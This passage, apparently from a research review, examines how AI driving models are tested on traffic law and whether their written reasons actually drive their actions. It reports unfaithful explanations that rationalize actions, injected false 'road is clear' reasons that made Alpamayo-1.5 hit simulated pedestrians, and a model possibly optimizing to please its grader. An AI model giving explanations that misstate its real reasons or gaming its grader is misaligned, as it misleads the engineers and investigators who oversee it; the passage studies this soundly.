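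A model can also pass this kind of test but be unable to apply what it knows to traffic scenes. Jian and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B answered textbook-style driver's license questions well. But when they gave it tagged traffic scenes without any legal text, its lists of required and prohibited behaviors had little in common with the correct ones. The F1 scores for single-word overlap were 0.23 for required behaviors and 0.15 for prohibited ones.

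### Who goes first in the picture?

The image part of DriveQA tests whether models can apply the rules to a scene. Wei and colleagues placed vehicles at random on different sides of intersections in the CARLA simulator and gave each vehicle its own color so that questions could refer to it. They took pictures from the front and from above, at T-junctions and crossroads, in varying weather and light. Other image questions cover 220 American traffic signs.

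GPT-4o identified about 94% of the signs correctly but answered only 51% to 60% of the intersection questions correctly. The smaller models mostly scored close to 25%, the expected score for guessing among four options. GPT-4o scored 97% on the text questions, but that result isn't directly comparable because those questions were different and came with handbook passages. Even so, the difference suggests that GPT-4o knew the priority rules much better than it could apply them to a picture.

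Before fine-tuning, Mini-InternVL, a model with 2 billion parameters, did about as well as guessing on DriveQA's intersection questions. Afterward, it correctly answered 82% to 87% of those about T-junctions and 74% to 76% of those about crossroads. The training and test images came from the same simulator, so the scores could be lower on real streets. DriveQA also uses still pictures, which don't show speed, so it can't test whether a model recognizes that an oncoming car is too close for a left turn.

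A model may score well without using the picture. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on about 27,000 yes-or-no questions about bad weather and junctions. The models still gave confident driving decisions when given a blank image. They answered consistently when a question was reworded, but did little better than chance when it was negated. A model with this weakness might answer "yes" both to "Must the driver yield?" and to "Is the driver free not to yield?"

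PaliGemma and SmolVLM had the same overall accuracy on the weather questions, 66.7%, but their errors were very different. PaliGemma was about equally accurate on questions whose answer was "yes" and those whose answer was "no", while SmolVLM got 86% of the "no" questions right but only 44% of the "yes" questions. If SmolVLM made the same errors on right-of-way questions, it would miss more than half of the situations in which the car has to yield.

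The opposite bias, toward caution, is harder to notice because it looks like good driving. When Ma and colleagues removed the images from their questions about six countries, InternVL3-8B still answered 49% correctly, compared with 61% with them. They attribute this partly to the models' tendency to choose cautious actions such as slowing down or yielding. A right-of-way test therefore needs plenty of scenes in which the ego vehicle has priority, or a model that always yields will appear to know the law.

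### When rules combine or conflict

Most theory questions involve a single rule, but the Los Angeles left turn involves three provisions. *DriveCombo* criticizes earlier datasets for relying on single-rule questions. One of these datasets, from *Can LVLMs Obtain a Driver's License?* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2025), has more than a million items from handbooks, theory tests and simulated road tests. DriveCombo has about 70,000 multiple-choice questions on the traffic rules of the United States, China, Britain, Japan and Australia. Each question comes with four frames from a simulated drive, so DriveCombo mainly tests whether a model can apply the law to a scene.

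The questions have five levels of difficulty. The researchers tested 14 models and then fine-tuned some of the smaller ones. The table shows the three best models and Qwen3-VL-8B, which did best after fine-tuning. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Level | What the question combines | GPT-5 pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
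| 1 | A single rule | 86.9 | 83.8 | 85.7 | 72.5 → 90.3 |
| 2 | Compatible rules about fixed features, such as signs | 83.7 | 82.2 | 77.2 | 66.6 → 89.8 |
| 3 | Compatible rules about other road users | 72.1 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 63.8 → 83.7 |
| 4 | Compatible rules of both kinds | 69.8 | 69.6 | 68.0 | 55.4 → 78.7 |
| 5 | Rules that conflict | 44.2 | 44.0 | 43.1 | 35.0 → 60.2 |

Thirty human drivers answered 100 randomly chosen questions from each level and got more than 98% right.

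The level-five scores are even weaker than they look because guessing earns 25%. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest. Its score *s* is then

s = k + (1 − k) / 4, so k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75

For GPT-5 pro at level five, *k* is about 0.26. The true share could be lower, because a model can often rule out one or two options without knowing the answer.

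Most of the table concerns scenes with two rules. Scores fall as the number of rules grows. The Los Angeles turn would roughly belong to level four with three rules, since it involves a traffic light, a moving car and a pedestrian. GPT-5 pro scored 66% on such questions and 35% on questions with five conflicting rules.

The difficulty was mostly in deciding which rule should take priority, and misreading the images explained little of it. When the researchers replaced the images with written descriptions, GPT-5 pro's score at level five rose by only three percentage points, to 47%.

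### What counts as the right answer to a conflict

At level five, one rule requires an action and another forbids it. The researchers settle such conflicts with a fixed order of priority, from highest to lowest: pedestrian safety, emergency vehicles, officers' directions, traffic lights, signs, road markings, right-of-way, defensive driving and emergency exceptions.

The instructions for the model that wrote the questions include one conflict question in shortened form. A driver is approaching a fallen traffic cone at night. One rule forbids changing lanes at night, in rain or in fog. The driver can use a brief gap in the traffic, stay in the lane, adjust slightly, or brake firmly and stop. The correct answer is to stay in the lane.

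A traffic lawyer would probably object, because a fuller version of the rule elsewhere in the instructions also mentions that the driver can't confirm a safe distance. The question writer had to choose just one condition, such as night, so a rule that may have banned only unsafe lane changes became a ban on changing lanes after dark.

The order of priority is also doubtful outside China. The paper cites only Chinese law for it, although the questions also cover four other countries. Somebody has to choose the order, as with the rankings in logical encodings, and a model that disagrees with it isn't necessarily wrong about British or American law.

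Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions and checked them together with GPT-5 pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A question entered the benchmark only if all three models accepted its answer, and human experts checked a random 5% of the accepted questions. But when the three models answered the level-five questions themselves, with the scene described in words, each chose the accepted answer less than half the time. When checking the questions, they may have approved whatever answer was marked as correct, which would be a reason not to let language models grade legal explanations unsupervised.

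One of the worked examples, about an ambulance approaching from behind, contains a clear mistake. The answer key gives B, keeping the same speed, but the explanation underneath states that A, pulling over to let the ambulance pass, is correct. Still, the human drivers' score of 98% suggests that such mistakes are rare in the finished questions, or at least that ordinary drivers can tell which answer the question writer intended.

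Fine-tuning let the small Qwen model beat GPT-5 pro at every level. It accounted for most of the model's 22-point gain in average score, while step-by-step reasoning and retrieved passages together added only about 4 points. However, the training and test questions came from the same process, so the model may have learned the researchers' order of priority and the question writer's habits more than the law.

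The results also don't show how well the models handle right-of-way in particular, because questions about yielding are mixed with others about headlights, parking and speed, and the paper gives no separate score for yielding.

GPT-5 pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all date from 2025. Newer models would probably do much better, but tests published since then give little evidence of how much. Gangisetty and colleagues used only small open models, and Ma and colleagues deliberately left out closed ones. In *TRIP-Evaluate*, Gong, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a more varied group on 837 transportation tasks and found that performance on text was improving but that reasoning under rules remained a substantial weakness. These results date from May, so they may also be out of date.

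### Making a simulated car break the law

A simulator can show what a driving system does, not just what a model would choose when asked a question. DriveCombo turned some of its scenes into 15 short simulated drives and tested two older driving systems, UniAD and VAD, on them. Each succeeded on two of the 15 drives. Their driving scores were about 27 out of 100, compared with 46 and 42 on Bench2Drive, an existing set of simulated drives. These scores measure driving in general, so they don't show how often the systems failed to yield.

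A more targeted approach searches for violations. In *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn ten Chinese and American traffic rules into descriptions of how a car might break them. A program built scenes from these descriptions, ran them, and kept changing them to make a violation more likely. It got Apollo, the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, to break all ten rules, in about five minutes per rule on average.

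This testing is useful for finding faults before a car goes on the road, but it doesn't measure how often Apollo breaks the law in ordinary traffic. The verdicts also depend on how the rules are written. In Liu and colleagues' formula for crosswalks, a car violates the rule if it is moving inside the crosswalk while a pedestrian is walking there. Taken literally, this includes a car that was already in the crosswalk when the pedestrian stepped out.

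Cars can also yield without following the rule. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tested a driving program that had learned by driving among copies of itself (self-play). The program was tested at stop lines on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu, then again with the lines hidden from it. Its yielding changed in only one scenario, where a car that had failed to yield began to do so once the line was hidden. Counting only how often the program yielded would have made it seem to obey lines that it mostly ignored.

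### Twenty cars in virtual traffic

Jian and colleagues tested how automated vehicles behave on real roads. At a national competition in China, they monitored 20 vehicles from leading research institutions in 15 scenarios. They designed the scenarios to provoke violations, using road markings and situations in which human drivers often break the law. In several scenarios, another vehicle did something difficult to respond to just as the test car approached.

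Doing this in real traffic would have been dangerous, so the researchers used mixed reality. Real test cars drove on real roads, but the surrounding traffic existed only in software. A computer in the trunk received the paths of the test car and the virtual road users, compared them with requirements from Chinese traffic law, and reported any violation. Experts later checked all the results and found them correct.

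More than half of the systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles, oncoming cars going straight at intersections without signals, and pedestrians at marked crosswalks. Of the 20 systems, 17 (85%) made illegal maneuvers across lane markings. Some crossed double yellow lines or changed lanes across solid white lines, while others kept driving on top of broken lines.

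Jian and colleagues think that many of the systems represent other road users mainly as physical objects, such as boxes with a position and size, and don't represent who has priority. Such a planner can calculate that it won't hit an oncoming car and then turn in front of it, forcing the driver to brake. It could also stop for a pedestrian in its path but drive past one who is about to step into it. This would explain how a system can avoid collisions and still break right-of-way rules.

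The diagnosis is plausible, but the test didn't establish it, because the monitor recorded the cars' paths and not their internal calculations. A system could represent priority correctly and still misjudge a gap or brake too late. The virtual road users presumably reached the cars as data, without passing through the cameras. If so, camera errors can't explain the failures to yield, which supports the diagnosis. A researcher could test it directly by giving the planner an explicit label for who has priority and seeing whether the violations stop.

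The figures also don't predict how often a driverless taxi breaks the law. The systems came from research institutions, the scenarios were meant to be difficult, and a system counted toward the 85% even if it crossed a line illegally only once. Human drivers didn't take the same test, so there is no human baseline. Still, the failures happened in situations as common as a left turn across oncoming traffic, and a system that failed there might have been able to state the left-turn rule correctly.

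### A right answer is not a right citation

Here is how the main tests compare:

| Test | What it measures | How it judges the legal reason |
|---|---|---|
| DriveQA, text | Knowledge | By shared words with a reference explanation |
| Irish and Austrian theory questions | Knowledge | It doesn't |
| DriveQA, images | Application to a scene | It doesn't |
| DriveCombo, questions | Application to a scene | It doesn't |
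| Liu and colleagues' simulation | Conduct | It doesn't |
| Field test of 20 vehicles | Conduct | It doesn't |

None of these tests shows that a model can give a correct legal explanation. As with DriveReg's labels, a model can get full marks for choosing to wait at the Los Angeles junction even if it relies on the wrong section of the law, or on none.

Adding the citation to the multiple-choice options would help only a little. A model would just have to pick "section 21801(a)" from a list of four, while a car has to find it in the whole vehicle code. The car also has to determine that section 21950 applies, which a question with one correct answer can't test.

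Researchers could build a better test from the existing data. Each DriveCombo question comes from one or more known rules, so they could have models list the rules that apply and then calculate precision and recall. The simulator also tracks every vehicle's position, so a program could check the facts in a model's answer. There is still no standard way to grade the whole explanation.

### A scoring sheet for legal explanations

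A grader could give each part of an explanation 2 points if it is correct and complete, 1 if it is partly correct, and 0 if it is wrong or missing:

| Part | What earns 2 points |
|---|---|
| Facts | Every stated fact matches the scene, and no fact that affects the outcome is missing |
| Provision | The explanation cites all the provisions that apply, down to the subdivision, and no others |
| Application | It connects the conditions in each provision to the facts, including vague ones such as "hazard" |
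| Exceptions | It deals with exceptions and competing rules that could change the result |
| Conclusion | It correctly states whether the law requires, permits or forbids the action, and this follows from the rest |

The full explanation for the Los Angeles left turn is a good one to try it on. It cites section 21451(a) for the green light, section 21801(a) for the oncoming car and section 21950(a) for the pedestrian, and gives the facts that make each of them apply. Here is a flawed explanation of the same stop:

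> The vehicle is waiting because an oncoming car has the right-of-way at this intersection under section 21800. The light is green, so the vehicle will turn as soon as the car has passed.

The flawed explanation is shorter and easier to read, and a passenger might well prefer it. The scores are very different:

| Part | Good explanation | Flawed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 2 | 1: the car is there, but the pedestrian is missing |
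| Provision | 2 | 0: section 21800 is the wrong one, and the right ones are missing |
| Application | 2 | 0: nothing shows why the car has priority |
| Exceptions | 1: it doesn't mention section 21801(b) | 0: it overlooks that section 21800 excludes junctions with signals |
| Conclusion | 2 | 1: waiting is right, but turning after the car has passed is not |
| Total | 9 | 2 |

The good explanation loses a point because section 21801(b) allows a driver to turn left after yielding and signaling. A careful explanation would add that the vehicle can't rely on that subsection yet, since the oncoming car is still a hazard.

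The total can be misleading. An explanation with perfect facts and a wrong provision could score 8 out of 10 and still be useless to a court, so a 0 on any part should count as a failure. The parts also overlap, so the flawed explanation loses points under both provision and exceptions for the same mistake about section 21800. Researchers should therefore publish the scores for each part. Developers could then also see whether to improve the perception software, if facts are missing, or the search, if provisions are wrong.

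A program could grade the facts in a simulator, and also the provisions if lawyers had listed the correct ones beforehand. A person with legal training has to grade the application and exceptions. Two lawyers should grade the same explanations independently, because they may disagree about whether a car six seconds away is a hazard. If they often disagree, the score for application depends as much on the grader as on the model.

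Graders also need to know the exact time of the decision, because even the good explanation becomes wrong once the oncoming car has passed.

The sheet leaves out faithfulness because a grader can't judge it from the text. A car that was only copying the car in the next lane could still earn 9 points for its account of the law.

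## Testing whether the stated reason produced the action

At the Los Angeles junction, a vision-language-action model can generate an explanation that has the facts right, cites section 21801(a) and reaches the right conclusion. That explanation is still a rationalization if the car would have waited regardless of what the explanation said.

To test whether the stated reason produced the action, a researcher has to change one thing, such as the sentence stating the reason, keep everything else the same, and see whether the vehicle's path changes too. Observing more stops won't answer the question, because the sentence and the path are both based on the same image and will usually agree even if the reason didn't produce the action.

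### How far did the path move?

Most of these experiments measure the change with *average displacement error* (ADE). A planner outputs a series of positions at fixed times. ADE takes the distance between two paths at each of these times and averages the distances:

ADE = (‖a₁ − b₁‖ + ‖a₂ − b₂‖ + … + ‖aₙ − bₙ‖) / n

Here a₁ and b₁ are the first positions on the two paths, and n is the number of positions. If the paths are 0, 1 and 5 meters apart after one, two and three seconds, the ADE is 2 meters. Developers normally use the ADE to compare a planned path with the one a human drove, so a lower number is better. In a faithfulness test, both paths come from the same model, one before the change and one after, so a higher number means only that the change had a larger effect.

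Average displacement error (ADE) is a crude measure for legal purposes. An error of half a meter can put a car over a stop line, while an error of three meters on an open road may reflect only a small difference in speed.

### A planner that didn't need to look

An early study of the problem trained models with and without written reasons. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, built a dataset of about 50,000 driving scenes, each with camera images, the human driver's path and a written reason. They also gave the models text describing the car's current motion, its recent positions and its route. Then they trained versions of a model with 7 billion parameters, leaving out a different ingredient each time, and scored the paths for the next three seconds out of 100:

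| What the model had | Score against the human's path | Score when driving in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route, written reasons | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Images, motion and route | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Motion and route only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images and written reasons only | 54.6 | 79.2 |

Neither learning to write reasons nor seeing the images made a difference to the model's driving. The model could apparently score well by continuing the car's recent motion. This is partly a weakness of the benchmark, because a car that is already braking for a red light usually keeps braking, and three seconds is a short time. But the result still shows that a model can write sensible reasons about a scene while planning a path that hardly depends on it.

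Song and colleagues then mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded past movement, so that a car drifting left seemed to have drifted right. The planned maneuver also reversed direction. The written reason still correctly supported a left turn while the path went right, and the researchers found this contradiction in every sample they inspected.

They also replaced the decision in the model's written reason with an incompatible one from another scene and let the model continue from there. Its score in simulation fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. The score measures how good the path is, so it could miss small shifts in the path, but a planner that followed the wrong decision would have lost many more points.

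The training data may have encouraged the split between reasoning and driving. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasons after seeing where the human driver went next, but was instructed to write as if it were predicting this. The driving model therefore learned from explanations fitted to a known result. Song and colleagues call the written reasoning a byproduct of training. Their main experiments used fairly small models they trained themselves, so the result might not hold for systems that companies have built to connect reasons with driving.

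### Editing the reason

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four such systems in October. Two were NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5, whose path planner has access to both the images and the written reason. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then its path in a single sequence. ORION answers several rounds of questions about the scene and compresses the result into a vector for its planner.

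The researchers let each model write its reason, edited the text, and had the model plan a path from the edited version. The images, the car's past motion and the random numbers stayed the same. They made five kinds of edit:

- deleting the text
- replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length
- inserting a decision from another scene
- negating the decision with a fixed template, for example by turning a stop for a pedestrian into a statement that the path is clear
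- having a language model rewrite the decision, for example from nudging left around a truck to nudging right

A model might react to any change in wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. Manalu and colleagues therefore also had a language model paraphrase each reason, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect of an edit = ADE(edited, original) − ADE(paraphrased, original)

Suppose the path moves 0.84 meters when researchers rewrite the decision to change its meaning and 0.20 meters when they only paraphrase it. The effect of the changed meaning is then 0.84 − 0.20 = 0.64 meters. The two distances are invented, but 0.64 meters is the average effect the researchers found for rewritten decisions in Alpamayo-1.5.

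For comparison, they blanked the cameras and measured how far the path moved. They used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. These are the average effects in meters:

| Model and dataset | Deleted | Filler | Other scene's decision | Negated | Rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
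| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. For ORION, rewriting the decision moved the path slightly less than a paraphrase did, so the number is negative. Alpamayo-1.5 was the only model that clearly responded to all three changes of meaning. Rewriting its decisions had an effect of 0.64 meters, the largest of any change of meaning on any model and 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

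Manalu and colleagues conclude that the coupling between reasons and driving is weak. That seems right for AutoVLA and ORION, but 19.46% is harder to interpret. Blanking the cameras removes the entire scene, so it should have a huge effect. Changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" should move a car by perhaps a meter, even if the planner follows the text exactly. It would be fairer to compare the effect of each edit with the movement that the edited sentence calls for, which is much larger for a stop than for a nudge.

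The result for deleted text may matter more for explanations. Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason changed its planned path barely more than paraphrasing it did. A wrong reason can steer this model, but without a reason it plans much the same path from the images and the car's motion. When the stated reason agrees with the planner's other inputs, as it usually will, the planner might have produced much the same path without it.

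### Reasons that can cause a crash

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Uber's self-driving laboratory found a stronger effect in the same model. They tested it in the CARLA simulator and checked the direction of each change. On an empty road, they repeatedly replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reason with one about a car ahead. After 5.9 seconds, the model had driven 20 meters less than with its own reasons. A reason to accelerate made it plan longer paths.

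They then put obstacles on the simulated road and inserted the false claim that the road was clear. When the model used its own reasons, it always stopped. With the false reason, it hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it still stopped for a car blocking the lane. The text could apparently override what the cameras showed when the obstacle was hard to see, but not when it filled the view.

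These effects are probably larger than they would be on real streets. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real recordings, so CARLA's artificial images are unfamiliar to it, and a model that gets less from its cameras may rely more on the text. But Manalu and colleagues found effects in the same direction on real images.

ORION's text also affected its driving, but the effect depended little on what the text meant. Nguyen and colleagues took a reason that had made ORION brake and inserted it throughout another drive. This shortened the planned path by an average of 0.44 meters. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 meters, and the word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 meters.

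Yet ORION's stated intentions matched its driving more often than Alpamayo-1.5's did. An evaluator who checked only for this match would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. ORION's words and driving matched because both depended on the same images. Alpamayo-1.5's stated intention was often still to slow down after the car had slowed to a crawl, which counted as a mismatch.

The evidence on Alpamayo-1.5 is mixed. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the model's reasoning with contradictory versions, and its path stayed exactly the same. This was done for only one scene, so it shows that the reasoning can fail to affect the path but not how often this happens. The paper's main test asked 13 models 7,285 questions about what was influencing the car in a scene and what would happen if it changed. The models that answered best were no better at predicting paths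 (the correlation was −0.1). A model can therefore be good at explaining driving without being good at driving, though a comparison between models can't establish whether any one model's stated reasons produce its actions.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026), a paper on monitoring these models while they drive, cites an experiment by Priyadershi and Frtunikj with a more favorable result. They disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor data and found that its path changed 5.3 times as much when the stated reason also changed. A changed reason is therefore a useful warning sign. But a disturbance big enough to change the reason might have changed the path anyway, so the result doesn't show that the change in reason caused the change in path.

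### Does "left" mean left?

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models went in the direction they announced, without editing anything. They took every scene in which the stated reason committed the car to moving left or right, and looked at which side the planned path ended on:

| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Median distance between "left" and "right" endpoints |
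|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7.06 meters |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | not given |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 0.01 meters |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 0.27 meters |

For both Alpamayo models, this is about what chance would produce. The shape of the road could account for much of this apparently serious failure. Alpamayo often announces a nudge, a small shift within the lane to get past an obstacle. The measure counts only the side on which the path ends, and the paper describes no correction for curves, so a bend in the road could outweigh the nudge.

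A car at 30 miles per hour covers about 86 meters in the 6.4 seconds that Alpamayo plans ahead. On a curve of radius R, a car that follows its lane for a distance s ends up about s² / 2R to the side of where it was first pointing. That is 12 meters for a radius of 300 meters, and 1.2 meters for a radius of 3,000 meters, where the road looks almost straight. If the 3,000-meter curve bends right and the car correctly nudges half a meter to the left, it still ends up 0.7 meters to the right, and the test counts this as a contradiction.

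Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) anticipated this problem in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, where they had a language model label driving maneuvers. They warned the model that on a curving road the path shifts sideways even if the car only keeps its lane, so sideways distance alone is not evidence of a maneuver. They also defined a nudge within the lane as temporary. If the car has passed the obstacle and returned to the middle of its lane by the end of the planned path, the endpoint would not show the nudge.

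Curves probably don't explain every contradiction, because Manalu and colleagues also show individual scenes in which Alpamayo-1.5's path doesn't match its stated reason. But the figure of 71 out of 155 doesn't distinguish between a model whose path doesn't follow its stated reasons and one that makes small, correct nudges on winding roads. Measuring the largest sideways distance from the center of the lane would account for both the curves and the small nudges.

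AutoVLA's high score is also weaker evidence than it seems. Its "left" and "right" paths ended seven meters apart, so many of them were probably turns, which are too large for a gentle curve to hide. AutoVLA also receives driving instructions as input. An instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a path to the left, even if the path planner never used the word. Changing the meaning of AutoVLA's text had small effects, which suggests that something like this happens.

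### Erasing the pedestrian

The edits test whether the path follows the stated reason, but not whether the object named in the reason affected the car's decision. If the stated reason for stopping is a pedestrian, removing the pedestrian from the images should change both the reason and the path.

Manalu and colleagues tried this on PhysicalAI-AV. A program found the object that the model had named, such as a stopped truck, and outlined it in every frame from every camera, and people corrected the outlines. An image-editing model then erased the object along with its shadow and reflections, since the driving model could otherwise infer a car from the red glow of its taillights. The researchers discarded scenes in which traces remained, leaving 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. Each model then wrote a new reason and planned a new path.

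The new reasons never mentioned the erased object as still present, so the models weren't just producing stock phrases. But the new path didn't always follow the new reason. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 first nudged right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, its explanation described a nudge to the left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

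The researchers did not alter the record of the car's past motion, which makes it harder to interpret a planned path that stays the same after the truck is removed. If the recorded driver had already begun to steer around the truck, that movement was still in the model's input, and Song and colleagues' results suggest that a planner may continue it. A cleaner test would remove the object at the start of a simulated drive, before the car has reacted to it.

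### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Developers can also train for faithfulness, as NVIDIA did by using reinforcement learning to reward paths that matched the stated reason. *Alpamayo-R1* gives an example in which the model wrote that it would follow the car ahead but drifted into another lane. After this training, it stayed in its lane. The reward may also have increased the text's influence on the driving. The published version of Alpamayo-R1 was trained without reinforcement learning and Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with it. In experiments by Manalu and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues, the meaning of the text had more effect on Alpamayo-1.5. However, Nguyen and colleagues note that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, which may explain some of the difference.

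In July 2026, Foutter and colleagues examined how this kind of training affects the model's reasons. They distinguish *functional* reasoning, which improves the driving, from *faithful* reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. For 200 samples, an annotator compared the reasons Alpamayo wrote before and after reinforcement learning and judged whether they fit the scene. The training often brought the path closer to the human driver's even when the reason was no better or worse than before. The model seems to have improved partly in ways that don't appear in its reasons.

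Foutter and colleagues then trained their own model to write a description of the scene, a justification and a decision before its path. They check five links:

1. Does the scene description match the image?
2. Does the justification follow from the scene description?
3. Does the decision follow from the justification?
4. Does the path carry out the decision?
5. Does the path do what the justification describes?

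A model that waited at the Los Angeles junction only because it was copying a stopped car could pass all five checks if it wrote that it was yielding to the oncoming car. Foutter and colleagues therefore call the checks necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They argue that the steps must be consistent if each one produced the next, but a model can also write a consistent explanation and calculate its path some other way.

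Even "necessary" is too strong for the kind of faithfulness an investigator needs. Suppose the software detects a pedestrian who isn't there, reports the pedestrian and brakes for that reason. The explanation fails the first check because it doesn't match the image, but it correctly states why the car braked, which is what an engineer would want to know. The argument depends on the assumption that when one step leads to another, the second makes sense in light of the first. A badly mistaken model can violate that assumption and still give faithful explanations.

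To use the checks in training, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro label 40,000 examples and trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to imitate its judgments. Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the check. The reward for each answer was

R = −ADE + Σ log P(consistent) + format reward

where ADE is the distance from the human driver's path, and the sum covers the five checks. A check that Pinocchio considers 90% likely to pass costs only 0.1, while one it considers 1% likely to pass costs 4.6. One glaring inconsistency therefore outweighs several small doubts. The format reward makes the model keep to the required structure.

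On about 20,000 German driving scenes, with training only on American ones, the results were:

| Training | Passed all five checks | ADE from the human's path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7% | 6.12 meters |
| Reward for accurate paths | 43.4% | 4.17 meters |
| Also a reward for reasons like those in the training data | 57.5% | 4.28 meters |
| Also a reward for consistency | 61.4% | 4.32 meters |

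The reward for consistency made the model's answers more consistent but slightly less accurate. Nearly four in ten answers still failed at least one check. Gemini also both graded the answers and provided the labels for Pinocchio, so the model may have learned to give answers that Gemini rates highly as well as consistent ones.

Foutter and colleagues also had Gemini add dangers such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model gave both a correct reason and a correct path in 7.6% of them (about five scenes), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5. They describe this as 1.6 times the rate, but with so few successes, the difference could easily be chance.

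### Changing the rule and keeping the scene

These experiments concern ordinary driving reasons, such as a truck in the way, and none tests whether a legal provision influenced an action. A model's action might depend heavily on the sentence "a car is coming" and not at all on "section 21801(a) requires the vehicle to yield".

The missing experiment would change only the rule given to the system and keep the scene the same. When DriveReg moved from Boston to Singapore, both the legal documents and the streets changed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the law. The Los Angeles left turn would need a small adjustment to work as a test. With the oncoming car three seconds away, turning would be unsafe, so the car should wait whatever the law is. The law can affect the decision only if both waiting and going are physically safe.

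So let the pedestrian be gone and the oncoming car be six seconds away. The turn takes four seconds, which leaves a gap of two. The researcher tells the system that it is in an invented country, so that it can't fall back on Californian law it learned in training, and supplies one of these rules on left turns:

| Rule supplied | Correct action | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yield unless the turn ends at least 1 second before an oncoming car arrives | Turn | The rule permits the turn because the gap is 2 seconds |
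| The same rule in different words | Turn | The same |
| Yield unless the turn ends at least 3.7 seconds before an oncoming car arrives | Wait | The rule forbids the turn because the gap is only 2 seconds |
| The 1-second rule, plus a changed rule on parking | Turn | The same as for the 1-second rule, with no mention of parking |

The reworded rule serves the same purpose as Manalu and colleagues' paraphrase. The car either turns or waits, so the researcher can count decisions instead of measuring distances. Suppose the car waits in 90% of runs under the strict rule, 20% under the lenient one and 25% under the reworded lenient one. Switching from the strict rule to the lenient one changes the waiting rate by 70 percentage points, and rewording the lenient rule changes it by 5, so the effect of the rule's meaning is 70 − 5 = 65 percentage points. The researcher would repeat this in many scenes,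 including some in which the new rule gives the ego vehicle priority, because otherwise a car that always waits would appear to be following the rule.

The action and the citation can change independently:

| Action changes? | Citation changes? | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The supplied rule influences both |
| No | Yes | Only the text follows the rule, so the citation is a rationalization |
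| Yes | No | The rule influences the driving, but the explanation misreports it |
| No | No | The system ignores the supplied rule |

Even if the explanation and the path both change, the rule could be influencing each separately, as the images do in ORION. To find out whether the car acts on its written explanation, the researcher would have to keep the supplied rule and edit only the explanation, for example by replacing 3.7 seconds with 1 second. If the car still waits, it is following the rule without relying on the explanation.

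The original scene, with the car three seconds away, is useful as a safety check. The researcher could supply a rule that oncoming traffic must yield to turning vehicles. A good system would still wait and explain that it was avoiding a collision. If it turned in front of the car, it would be following the text as dangerously as Alpamayo-1.5 did when it drove into the pedestrian.

### Where the reason sits in the system

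How much of this testing a system needs depends on how its parts are connected:

| Design | Can the legal reason affect the action? | What needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| A planner that applies written rules | Yes, the rule helps choose the action | Whether the explanation names the rule that fired |
| A legal check that removes unlawful actions | Yes, through its verdict | Whether the verdict changed the choice, and whether the sentence explains the verdict |
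| A model that writes a reason before its path | Possibly | Whether changing the reason's meaning changes the path |
| A model whose planner has no access to the text | No | Only whether the explanation is legally correct |
| A separate program that explains the drive afterwards | No | Only whether the explanation is legally correct |

In some models, such as OmniDrive, the planner has no access to the written reasoning. Manalu and colleagues left OmniDrive out of their experiments because editing its reasoning could not have changed the planned path.

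DriveReg belongs in the second row. A car that uses DriveReg to choose actions can't take one that DriveReg has labeled non-compliant, so the label has a causal role by design. But if DriveReg rejects a turn when the planner already preferred to wait, the rejection doesn't change what the car does. To show whether the check changed the action, a log would have to record what the planner would have done without it. The explanation "the vehicle waited because the turn was unlawful" is true only if the planner would otherwise have turned.

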